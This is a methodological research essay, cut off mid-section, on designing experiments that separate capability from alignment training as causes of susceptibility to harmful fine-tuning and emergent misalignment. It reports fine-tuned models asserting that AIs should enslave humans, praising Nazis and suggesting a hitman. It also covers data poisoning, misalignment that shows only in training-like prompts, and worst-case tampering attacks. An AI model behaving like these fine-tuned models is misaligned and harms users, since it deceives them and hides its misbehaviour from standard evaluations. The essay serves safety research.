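# How to test whether capability or alignment training makes language models easier to misalign

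## What is being tested and the terms needed

Large language models generate text by predicting what comes next, one short piece at a time. Developers first train them on huge amounts of writing, which gives them their knowledge and skill, and then train them again to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who can train a model a little further can weaken the effects of this later training, deliberately or by mistake. In some experiments, training on a narrow set of bad examples has produced a model that gives harmful answers on subjects the examples didn't cover.

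Several research groups have reported that bigger models, or models that started out better behaved, change more under this treatment. Perhaps more capable models learn more from any data, including bad data, or perhaps safety training creates something that later training can undo. If capability is the cause, each new generation will probably be easier to corrupt, and the sensible response is to control who may train a model further and on what data. If safety training is the cause, developers are creating part of the weakness and might find a better way to do that training. Large released models are usually more capable than small ones and have had more safety training, so comparing them by size does little to show which explanation is right.

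### From base checkpoint to chat checkpoint

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over text and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output, also called parameters) so that it predicts each next token a little better. A token is a word or part of a word, and the researcher Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 1* that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The model saved at the end is the base checkpoint, and the only thing it reliably does is continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had been trained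 further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat checkpoint, which developers also call an instruct model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests x with good answers y and adjusts the weights to lower −log p(y | x), which makes the good answer more probable given the request. Next comes preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to the same request, one of which a person or another model preferred, and shifts the model towards the preferred kind. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the model tries repeatedly and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

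Alignment training is the part of training that aims to make the model behave as its developers intend, including refusing harmful requests. Developers can spread it over several stages, which makes it hard to isolate. Capability means how well the model performs tasks, as measured by benchmark scores. Parameter count often stands in for capability because it is easy to look up, but models of the same size can differ in capability. Lambert describes a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers released a second version with new post-training on mostly the same pretraining. So a chat checkpoint can differ from its base checkpoint in capability as well as in behavior.

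### Further training that does damage

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, and training changes only the narrow matrices B and A. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. With a W of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

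Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that contains harmful or subtly wrong answers. It works the same way as the supervised fine-tuning that made the model helpful, except that the target answers are bad. The bad answers can be a small minority of the data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) trained models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. In one of their scenarios, someone attacks the model deliberately. In another, a company wants a politically balanced model for editing news but curates its training data poorly and ends up with lopsided articles. Data with nothing visibly wrong in it can also weaken alignment, and *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes from earlier work that the choice of harmless examples affects how much.

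Often the damage is that the model stops refusing harmful requests. Another kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves broadly on unrelated questions. The result that made it famous first appeared in February 2025 and is reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security hole, with no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. When asked questions unrelated to programming, it also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm.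 On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

Betley and colleagues selected the eight questions partly because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that on 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6%. That is still a large change to come from training on a dataset about code. Three comparison models make the finding hard to dismiss. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one on secure code, another on examples of complying with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The model trained to comply went along with harmful requests, while the insecure-code model mostly went on refusing them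 and misbehaved elsewhere.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) have since tightened the definition in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They require that both the question and the bad content of the answer lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and that the change be a real change in behaviour. This excludes a model that has merely become worse at answering, and a model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice.

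Comparing models also requires a measure of susceptibility, which is how much misaligned behaviour a given fine-tuning attack adds to a model. Papers measure this increase from different baselines. Bowen and colleagues subtract the model's score before fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the score of a benign control, which is the same model fine-tuned in the same way on matched harmless data. They do this to separate the effect of the harmful content from the slight disturbance to alignment that any fine-tuning can cause.

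### Two explanations

The capability explanation is that stronger models learn more from the same data. Larger models need fewer examples to learn a given thing, and there is no obvious reason why this should apply only to good things. Bowen and colleagues tested this with small doses of poisoned data and report that larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. On this explanation, emergent misalignment would also require an inference, because the insecure-code examples never mention bad intentions. The model stayed well behaved when users in the training examples openly requested the flawed code, so Betley and colleagues suspect that it was picking up on what the answers implied about the assistant, which is that it quietly harms people. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* describes this inference as relatively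 advanced reasoning, which would be very surprising in a weak model. On this account, a strong model infers what sort of character writes such code and acts like that character everywhere, whereas a weak model only learns to write bad code.

The alignment explanation comes in two versions. In one, later training erodes alignment. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a model as a compressed record of all the data it has seen, of which the alignment data are a tiny share compared with the pretraining text. The paper derives that when new training disturbs the model, the change in how well it fits each older dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment set changes about a thousand times as much. The paper calls this tendency elasticity. In its experiments,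 aligned behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the model neared its pretraining behaviour. More deeply aligned models also returned to that behaviour faster, an effect the paper calls rebound, and this is the result that bears on susceptibility.

In the other version, later training inverts alignment. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, argue that teaching a model to be good means teaching it a clean distinction between good and bad. Once the model represents that distinction separately from everything else it knows, an attacker may be able to reverse it and leave the rest intact. The paper is an opinion article, and its main example is adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs. Fine-tuning is only a related method. Erosion should leave a model behaving roughly like its base checkpoint, whereas inversion could make it much worse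 than that.

Both explanations could be partly true. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models from several developers and found that susceptibility was associated with both a model's size and how well aligned it was to begin with. Domingues and colleagues still describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested.

### Why comparing two models decides nothing

Suppose a developer has released two chat models, Small and Large. Small has modest benchmark scores and received light alignment training. Large has much higher scores and received heavy alignment training. A researcher gives both the same harmful fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers rises by 5 percentage points for Small and 25 for Large. These numbers are invented.

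To know what caused the 20-point gap, the researcher would need a small model with heavy alignment training and a large model with light alignment training, neither of which exists. The table shows what their results would be in five possible scenarios.

| What is really going on | Small, light (measured) | Small, heavy (missing) | Large, light (missing) | Large, heavy (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
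| Only capability matters | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Only alignment training matters | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Each adds 10 points | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Neither matters without the other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Capability multiplies the harm by ten, heavy alignment training halves it | 5 | 2.5 | 50 | 25 |

The measured columns are identical in every row. In the last row, alignment training protects the model, yet comparing Small with Large still makes the heavily aligned model look five times as fragile.

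A confounder is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can create or hide a link between them. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of age, which raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, and so distorts any simple estimate of how deadly the disease is. Capability could similarly distort a test of whether heavy alignment training makes models more susceptible. The developer gave Large more safety work because a more capable model can do more harm, so capability is a confounder if it also affects susceptibility directly. In that case, it creates a false link in the table's first row and hides a real benefit in the last row.

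If the question is instead whether capability makes models more susceptible, alignment training may be a mediator, meaning something through which a cause produces its effect. Greater capability led the developer to add safety work, which may have made the model easier to corrupt. Similarly, in Schuler and colleagues' example, diet may carry part of the effect of poverty on heart disease. In the row where only alignment training matters, building a more capable model the way this developer does raises susceptibility by 20 points, while building one and keeping alignment training light doesn't raise it at all. Both results are correct. The first is useful for forecasting the developer's next release, and the second for deciding what to change in the training, because it shows that capability had no direct effect.

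Capability can also be the mediator. Post-training often raises benchmark scores, as it did for OLMoE, so it could raise susceptibility by making a model more capable.

The measurements can't show which of these roles a variable plays. Schuler and colleagues stress that the analyst has to specify this beforehand, from knowledge of how the variables came about. If our developer had set model size and the amount of safety work together from one budget, the budget would be the common cause and alignment training would no longer mediate the effect of size, even though the figures of 5 and 25 would be the same.

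Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The clearest example is the row in which neither cause matters without the other. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, define interaction as a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects, and they warn that whether it is present depends on the scale. The row where each cause adds 10 points has no interaction when harm is measured in points, because 5 plus 10 plus 10 is 25. It does have one when harm is measured in ratios, because each cause alone triples the harm, from 5 to 15, so the two together would raise it to 45 if they did not interact. An interaction is plausible here because Ji and colleagues found that elasticity increases with model size. If they are right, alignment training may erode faster in a large model than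 in a small one, and there may be no single answer to how much of the gap is due to capability and how much to alignment training.

### What each design holds fixed

Researchers get around the missing models in several ways, each with the same attack and the same outcome measure for every model it compares.

- Comparing the base and chat checkpoints of one model holds pretraining fixed and varies whether the model went through post-training.
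- Comparing sizes within a model family, as Bowen and colleagues did for eight families, holds the developer and the general training recipe fixed while the number of parameters changes.
- Varying safety training at one size holds the parameter count fixed, as when Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, gave models of 6.9 billion parameters different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI.
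- Testing the successive stages of an open pipeline, such as the one that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released with its intermediate checkpoints, holds the base model fixed while post-training advances.
- Weight arithmetic holds the original pair of checkpoints fixed and adds more or less of the alignment vector, which is the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its unaligned counterpart.
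- Regression across model families holds capability fixed only on paper, by estimating statistically how susceptibility varies with initial alignment among models of equal capability.
- A crossed design trains every size at every level of alignment training, so that each factor varies while the other stays put.

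## Choosing the outcome measure

All of these designs compare how susceptible different models are to misalignment, but there are several reasonable ways to measure this from a model's answers, and they don't always rank the models in the same order. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that supports either explanation, perhaps without noticing. It takes little effort to write down the measure, and the rules for which answers count, before comparing any models.

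The choice of outcome measure has already affected how well a study supports the claim that more aligned models are more fragile. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, models that started out more aligned tended to have larger drops in score after fine-tuning on insecure code. This link was strong (r = −0.60) but almost vanished once they subtracted the benign control (r = −0.15, p = 0.50).

### Four measures and one example

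The evaluation should put the same questions to three versions of a model: the original, a control copy given benign fine-tuning, and a copy given harmful fine-tuning. *Before*, *benign* and *after* are their respective shares of misaligned answers. For two invented models, A and B, these shares are 5%, 15% and 25% for A, and 20%, 21% and 36% for B.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | More susceptible |
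|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rate | after | 25% | 36% | B |
| Change | after − before | 20 points | 16 points | A |
| Excess over benign | after − benign | 10 points | 15 points | B |
| Headroom share | (after − before) / (1 − before) | 0.21 | 0.20 | Nearly tied |

Headroom is how much worse a model can get, measured as the percentage of its answers that are acceptable at the start. The headroom share is the fraction of that percentage the model loses, so 0 means that nothing changed and 1 means that every answer is misaligned. For example, if model A starts at 95% and loses 20 points while model B starts at 80% and loses 16, their headroom shares are about 0.21 (20/95) and 0.20 (16/80).

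The choice of measure also changes how real models rank. Domingues and colleagues use the headroom share in EMERGE, their benchmark of eight kinds of misbehaviour, and also report the raw changes. On deception, Google's Gemma-3-12B had the largest raw change, at 35 points against 27 for Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. Ministral had the largest headroom share, at 0.64 against Gemma's 0.59, because it was already deceptive on 58% of the test items before any fine-tuning, compared with 40% for Gemma. Headroom share also puts Gemma-4-31B, which rose 12 points from 70%, almost level with Llama-3.3-70B, which rose 24 points from 46%. For behaviours that start near zero, such as hostility to humans, the two measures are nearly the same.

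### What question each measure answers

The final rate is useful to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights or sell access to fine-tuning, who needs to know how misaligned the model could become. It is a poor measure of susceptibility, because a model that gave 36% misaligned answers both before and after fine-tuning would score the same as model B.

The change measures the effect of running the attack compared with leaving the model alone. This is the right comparison for an attacker, who has no reason to run a benign control. But it can mislead a researcher who wants to know whether starting alignment predicts susceptibility, because the change is calculated from the starting score. If a model happens to look better than it is in the first test, the error raises its starting score and exaggerates its later fall, so well-aligned models will seem to fall further even if there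 is no real effect. It is unclear how much of the −0.60 comes from this. Using one batch of answers to measure starting alignment and a separate batch to compute the change removes this source of error.

The excess over benign fine-tuning measures the effect of the harmful content, given that someone will fine-tune the model anyway. Research on emergent misalignment is about this effect. The excess is calculated without the starting score, so it avoids the trap.

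The headroom share is meant to measure the fraction of otherwise good answers that the attack turned bad. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) gives the formula an exact causal meaning. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a cause would produce an outcome in a case where neither was present; here, the chance that the attack would spoil an answer the original model would have got right. Without confounding, the headroom share is the lowest value this probability can have. Confounding isn't a concern within one model, because the researcher decides which copy to attack. The true value may be higher because the attack might also turn a few bad answers good, and the rates show only the net result.

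Dividing by headroom assumes that an attack of a given strength spoils a fixed share of a model's good answers. If the attack instead adds a fixed number of points to any model's misalignment score, dividing makes models that started out more misaligned look more fragile than they are. It also magnifies sampling error when little headroom is left.

For separating capability from alignment training, the excess over benign is probably the best main measure, but it leaves something out. The change splits into two parts:

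after − before = (benign − before) + (after − benign)

The first bracket is the drift that any fine-tuning causes, and the second is the excess. Model A's 20 points are 10 of drift and 10 of excess, while Model B's 16 are 1 of drift and 15 of excess. If alignment erodes under any new training, as Ji and colleagues' elasticity account implies, part of the effect should appear in the drift, and a study that reports only the excess will miss that part. Schreiber and Goldstein suspect that this explains their two correlations, since well-aligned models may lose more alignment in any fine-tuning while insecure code adds roughly the same amount of harm to every model. It makes sense to report both drift and excess, and to add the headroom share when the models start far apart.

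Comparing A's excess with B's takes a lot of data. With 400 independent answers from each version, the 5-point gap between them has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Shrinking the margin to the size of the gap takes around 1,100 answers per version. Answers to the same question also tend to resemble each other, so in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) counts questions rather than answers when testing for significance.

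### When a benign control is essential

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model much less safe. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), two older 7-billion-parameter models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, film-review sentiment or code, and the increase was larger when the data also contained harmful examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that 100 benign examples were enough to make models comply with over half of the harmful requests in a test set, even when the researchers picked the examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety.

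Those are failures to refuse, but broad misalignment can also appear without harmful data. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples of unpopular but innocent taste in art, music and colours. Of its coherent answers to the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study, 5.9% were misaligned. Another copy, trained on 200 factual answers about things like manure and stool samples, reached 4.5%. They cite a rate of 4.0% from earlier work that fine-tuned on deliberately insecure code. Without a control, a researcher could easily take a rate like that as evidence that the model had learned something from the insecure code.

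Drift can also go the other way. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The original model scored 75.5%, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on secure code and 63.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The insecure-code model therefore scored 12 points below the original model and 19.5 points below the secure-code control.

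A control is therefore essential if the claim is specifically about harmful content, or if the models being compared have had different amounts of alignment training and may drift by different amounts. It also matters when the effect is only a few points. It matters less if the goal is only to measure the total damage from a given attack. The controls in EMERGE barely moved on average (a headroom share of −0.02, compared with 0.23 for the harmful versions), but this was known only because Domingues and colleagues had trained them.

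The best control uses the same prompts, number of examples and settings as the fine-tuning run it is compared with, and changes only the answers. Domingues and colleagues had such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets. The exception was insecure code, whose secure-code control shared less than 5% of its prompts. Ministral-3-14B reached a headroom share of 0.28 when trained on that control, while no other control passed 0.09. So part of Ministral's apparent response to insecure code may come from being fine-tuned on any code.

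The control's data also has to be harmless. Nadaf fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on the same code, requested for teaching purposes. The original model gave no misaligned answers, the insecure-code copies gave 1.8% to 5.2%, and the teaching copies gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The model is therefore slightly susceptible when measured by the change from the original, but not when measured by the excess over the teaching control, which is negative. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in GPT-4o after the teaching version, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found it in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. Training on secure answers to the same requests gives a safer zero point for susceptibility.

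### Incoherent answers and refusals

Most studies use a second language model, the judge, to score each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and on coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Without the coherence threshold, garbled text would often count as misaligned, and a model that fine-tuning had only made incoherent would look malicious.

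The rule doesn't specify what to divide by. In Gupta and colleagues' art-and-music experiment, 918 of the model's 1,200 answers were coherent and 54 were misaligned, which is 5.9% of the coherent answers but 4.5% of all answers. If weaker models produce more garbled text, dividing by coherent answers raises their rates relative to those of stronger models. Fine-tuning also affects some models' coherence more than others'. In EMERGE, the share of coherent answers fell by 27 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and by 1 point for Gemma-4-31B, so the researchers were grading quite different fractions of the two models' output. They recalculated every result using only items that had a score both before and after fine-tuning, and the new results correlated perfectly with the old ones, which is reassuring for their data. The check is easy enough to repeat in any comparison.

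Refusals are harder to handle, because heavily aligned models refuse more. Suppose a heavily aligned model receives 100 dangerous requests, refuses 60, and gives 30 harmless answers and 10 harmful ones. A lightly aligned model refuses none of the same 100 requests and gives 20 harmful answers. The heavily aligned model's rate of harmful answers is 10% if the researcher counts refusals in the total and 25% if not, while the lightly aligned model's rate is 20% either way. Excluding refusals therefore makes the heavily aligned model look worse.

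Domingues and colleagues treat refusals differently depending on the behaviour being tested. They count refusals of dangerous requests as aligned answers, because refusing is the right response. For hallucination or deception they exclude refusals, because the judge has to compare each answer with a known fact and a refusal contains no claim to compare. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead relies on the coherence threshold to remove both garbled text and refusals. That is simpler, but a polite refusal is clear English, and whether it falls below the threshold depends on how the judge reads the word "coherent". Counting refusals separately avoids this problem and also shows whether fine-tuning changed how willing the model is to answer.

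### Lost ability that looks like bad intent

Fine-tuning can damage general ability, so some of what a judge marks as deception, hallucination or bad advice may be incompetence. For example, a model that has lost a fact can give the same wrong answer as one that is lying about it. If weak models lose more ability than strong ones, the extra errors will inflate their misalignment scores and could hide a real tendency for more capable models to be more susceptible.

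Domingues and colleagues test each model before and after fine-tuning on three benchmarks that need no judge, covering science knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They flag any result in which ability falls by more than 5 points while misalignment rises. Two of the eight models, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, lost more than that on average (6.7 and 5.9 points). Ministral also had the highest susceptibility, so lost ability may account for some of its score. But across all the models and datasets, the correlation between lost ability and the four behaviours most exposed to this problem was never stronger than −0.27. The harmful versions lost only about 1.5 points more than their controls, which is too little to explain most of the misalignment.

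### The judge and the questions

When Gupta and colleagues regraded the same answers, the misalignment rate for the art-and-music model ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which OpenAI model was the judge and whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. For a model trained on bad legal advice, changing the rule for a score of 30 alone moved the rate from 27% to 42%, because judges tend to give round numbers and many answers score exactly 30. Averaging over the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score, instead of using the single score it outputs, gave 32.7% under either rule. Some newer OpenAI models don't expose those probabilities, so they can't be used as judges for this method.

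Rankings of models seem to change less than misalignment rates when the judge or scoring method changes. Domingues and colleagues used two judges, from Meta and OpenAI, and both put the eight models in the same order. Trying fifteen combinations of the two thresholds only swapped neighbours among four closely spaced models. Schreiber and Goldstein classified the same models as emergently misaligned whether they used average scores or the share of bad answers. So a different judge probably wouldn't reverse the order of two models with a large gap between them, but it might if the gap is small. Rates from papers that used different judges aren't comparable.

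A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Domingues and colleagues compared their judges' labels with one person's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The judges averaged about 0.6, but scored only 0.44 and 0.36 on deception, the behaviour that fine-tuning changed most. Those two scores come from only a couple of dozen answers.

The choice of questions may matter even more. In Schreiber and Goldstein's repeat of the GPT-4o experiment, the insecure-code model scored 23 points worse than the control on a deception test and 1 point worse on a test of refusing harmful requests. Among the eight original questions, the gap was 32 points when the model was asked for its one wish and 2 points when a user said they were fed up with their husband. In EMERGE, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions,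 although their discrimination scores had risen.

A model can pass every standard question and still be misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, and the misalignment rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The rate was 25% when the instructions also asked for the answer inside a Python string, a format that resembles the training data. If more capable models are better at learning when to misbehave, which is plausible but unproven, a test that uses only standard questions would make them look safer than they are. It helps to ask each question both plainly and in a form that resembles the training data, and to report the two rates separately. Base checkpoints need a different format because they don't reliably answer questions.

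### What to record for every model

- The misalignment rates before fine-tuning, after benign fine-tuning and after harmful fine-tuning, on identical questions, with the number of answers and of separate training runs behind each.
- The numbers of incoherent answers, refusals and answers in the wrong format (such as bare code), so that a reader can recalculate the rate with a different denominator.
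- Capability scores for all three versions, from tests that need no judge.
- The judge's name and version, its full prompt, both thresholds, and whether a score exactly on a threshold counts.
- The questions, where they came from, and which ones resemble the training data.
- The raw answers, so that someone can grade them again with a different judge.

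## Giving every model an equally strong attack

Comparing models' susceptibility only makes sense if the attack was equally strong on each. Using the same examples, number of training steps, learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and LoRA rank doesn't ensure this, because models learn at different speeds. After forty identical steps, one model may have thoroughly learned to write insecure code while another has barely started, so a difference in their misalignment may show only that one learned more.

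For EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues trained all eight models, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, for one pass through each dataset at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a LoRA rank of 32. The same learning rate and rank don't have the same effect in every model. A learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another, which then looks robust because training has hardly changed it. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report a case in which raising the learning rate alone cut the number of steps an attack needed from 120 to 20.

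Using the same LoRA rank for every model may not make the attacks equally strong either. At rank 32, LoRA trains 1.6% as many parameters as a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains, but only 0.8% as many as an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix. It's hard to say whether this weakens the attack on the larger model, because that model has more matrices to change and may need a smaller change in each.

Schreiber and Goldstein kept the rank, the examples and the number of passes fixed, but chose a learning rate for each model using standard rules of thumb. That is probably fairer than using one learning rate for models that range from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. But if the rules are slightly wrong in a way that depends on model size, the error will look like an effect of size.

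### Four ways to equalize

Using the same attack settings for every model is still reasonable for some purposes, because it requires no extra measurements and leaves the researcher little room to adjust the attack after seeing the results. This approach relies on the assumption that a given amount of training has about the same effect on every model, which is most plausible for models of similar size and design.

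Another option is to train every model to the same training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the harmful answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models, mostly from the Qwen family, on narrow harmful datasets. In most cases, misalignment on unrelated questions rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They then looked for exceptions, where one run had both a lower loss and better behaviour than another, by training one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. The largest exception shrank as they added test questions, so it was probably mostly noise. Within one model, the final loss therefore seems to matter more than how training reached it.

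Equal loss is a less reliable sign of equally strong attacks when comparing different models. Loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens in different ways. A larger model also tends to start with a lower loss because it predicts most text better, so a small model may have to fit the harmful data much more closely to reach the same loss. Comparing each model's drop from its starting loss helps a little. A model can also lower its loss by copying the wording and format of the examples, which has nothing to do with harm. Zhang and colleagues note in their slides that misalignment fluctuates more at low loss, so two models matched there could still differ by chance.

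Matching on skill is more direct. The researcher measures how well each model performs the narrow bad task, for example how often it writes insecure code for new programming requests, and compares models with the same score. The test must be equally hard for every model to pass by accident, because a model that programs poorly may write insecure code without having learned to.

As a shortcut, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, divide the misalignment that appears in other domains by the misalignment the model learned in the training domain. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on invented tasks that each had two coherent answers, one of them labelled misaligned. The better the model had mastered a task before the attack, the more widely misalignment on that task spread to other domains. This is some support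 for the idea that competence helps misalignment spread, but it comes from six tasks in one tiny model.

The last option is to search for the settings that do the most harm to each model, instead of using a common dose. The search needs a limit on how much ability the model can lose, or it will favour settings that wreck the model. This approach assumes that the search gets about equally close to the true worst case for every model.

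### Two invented learning curves

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes Small and Large on insecure code with identical settings and tests both at four checkpoints. Skill is the share of new programming tasks on which the model writes insecure code. Misalignment is the model's misalignment rate minus that of a benign control, in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| Training step | Small: skill | Small: misalignment | Large: skill | Large: misalignment |
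|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0 | 40% | 1 |
| 20 | 40% | 1 | 60% | 4 |
| 40 | 60% | 4 | 80% | 12 |
| 80 | 80% | 12 | 90% | 20 |

Large and Small have the same number of points at 40%, 60% and 80% skill. Large looks three times as susceptible at step 40, with 12 points against 4, because it learns faster and has already reached 80% skill. Small reaches 80% skill at step 80, when it also has 12 points. If Large had 18 points at 80% skill, the bad habit would spread further in Large than in Small even at equal skill.

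Dividing misalignment by skill gives the wrong answer here. At step 40 the ratio is 0.07 for Small and 0.15 for Large, so Large still looks about twice as susceptible. The ratio works only if misalignment grows in proportion to skill, and in this example it grows faster.

Small never reached 90% skill, so the researcher has to train it for longer or leave that level out. Small also needed twice as many steps as Large to reach 80%, and extra steps can cause extra drift. Its benign control should therefore also run for 80 steps. Real checkpoints rarely land on the same skill levels, so the researcher will usually have to interpolate between them to match the models. The researcher should choose the level for the main comparison in advance.

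### What happens between checkpoints

Schreiber and Goldstein collected data of this kind for a different reason. They wanted to know whether a developer could stop training after a model had learned its task but before it became misaligned. For each model, their procedure was:

1. Fine-tune one copy on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, for about 40 steps, and save about eight checkpoints along the way.
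2. At each checkpoint, score the security of the code that the model writes for held-out tasks. This score falls as the model learns to write insecure code. Task progress is (initial score − current score) / (initial score − final score), as a percentage.
3. At each checkpoint, have the model complete 240 sentences, three times each, and have another language model rate the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.
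4. Work backwards from the last checkpoint to the latest one at which the insecure copy was not significantly less aligned than the secure copy (p ≥ 0.05). Task progress at that checkpoint is the share of the skill that the model learned before misalignment appeared.

Seven of their training runs ended in significant misalignment. By the last safe checkpoint, those models had learned 93% of the skill on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, was still safe at step 8 of 40, when it had learned 93% of the skill in one run and all of it in the other. Qwen3-235B varied more, with 97% in one run and 75% in the other, although the two runs were meant to differ only in random seed.

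Training on bad medical advice produced no such gap. All twelve models became misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other eleven had their last one within the first four steps. By then, those eleven had made 38.6% of their progress on average, and none had reached 90%. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between reckless advice about patients and test questions about harm and human safety. That seems right, but the 38.6% is progress in training loss, so it isn't on the same scale as the 93%, which is progress in skill. A model might learn to give bad advice in the first few steps and then spend the rest of training getting the wording right, in which case 38.6% of the progress in loss could correspond to much more of the progress in skill.

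Comparing models with this design requires a different progress measure, because task progress is relative to each model's own final score. If one model's security score falls from 90 to 10 and another's falls from 90 to 50, both finish at 100% progress, but the first has learned twice as much. It is better to match models on the raw security score.

A larger problem is that skill can stop rising before misalignment starts. In its second run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned the whole skill by step 8, when it was not significantly less aligned than its control. By the end of training, it was 4.4 points less aligned on the ten-point scale. Matching it with another model at "full skill" could therefore mean using either checkpoint. GPT-4o's misalignment also varied at nearly equal skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein reran the training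 at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, but its alignment gap from the control shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

Across their runs, task progress had an average correlation of only 0.07 with the alignment benchmark score, but 0.62 with truthfulness, so matching on skill probably works better for some outcomes than for others. I would therefore match models on skill while it is still rising, and on training loss or number of steps after it levels off. I would also save more checkpoints early in training, since eight evenly spaced ones can miss most of the rise in skill.

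The safe-checkpoint rule is also lenient. A real difference can be too small to reach significance with 720 completions, so a larger test would probably find misalignment earlier. Because the rule works backwards through training, one lucky result at a late checkpoint can hide misalignment that had already appeared. The early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B looked fine on ordinary prompts, but under three hostile or code-related system prompts, 43% to 48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the secure-code control. DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed closer to its control, so models with equal scores at an early checkpoint may have different amounts of hidden misalignment.

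### Searching for each model's worst case

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, took the worst-case approach with 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of attack. For each model and attack, an optimization program ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to pick the learning rate, the number of steps and a few other settings for the next. (One attack was too expensive to search, so it ran with fixed settings.)

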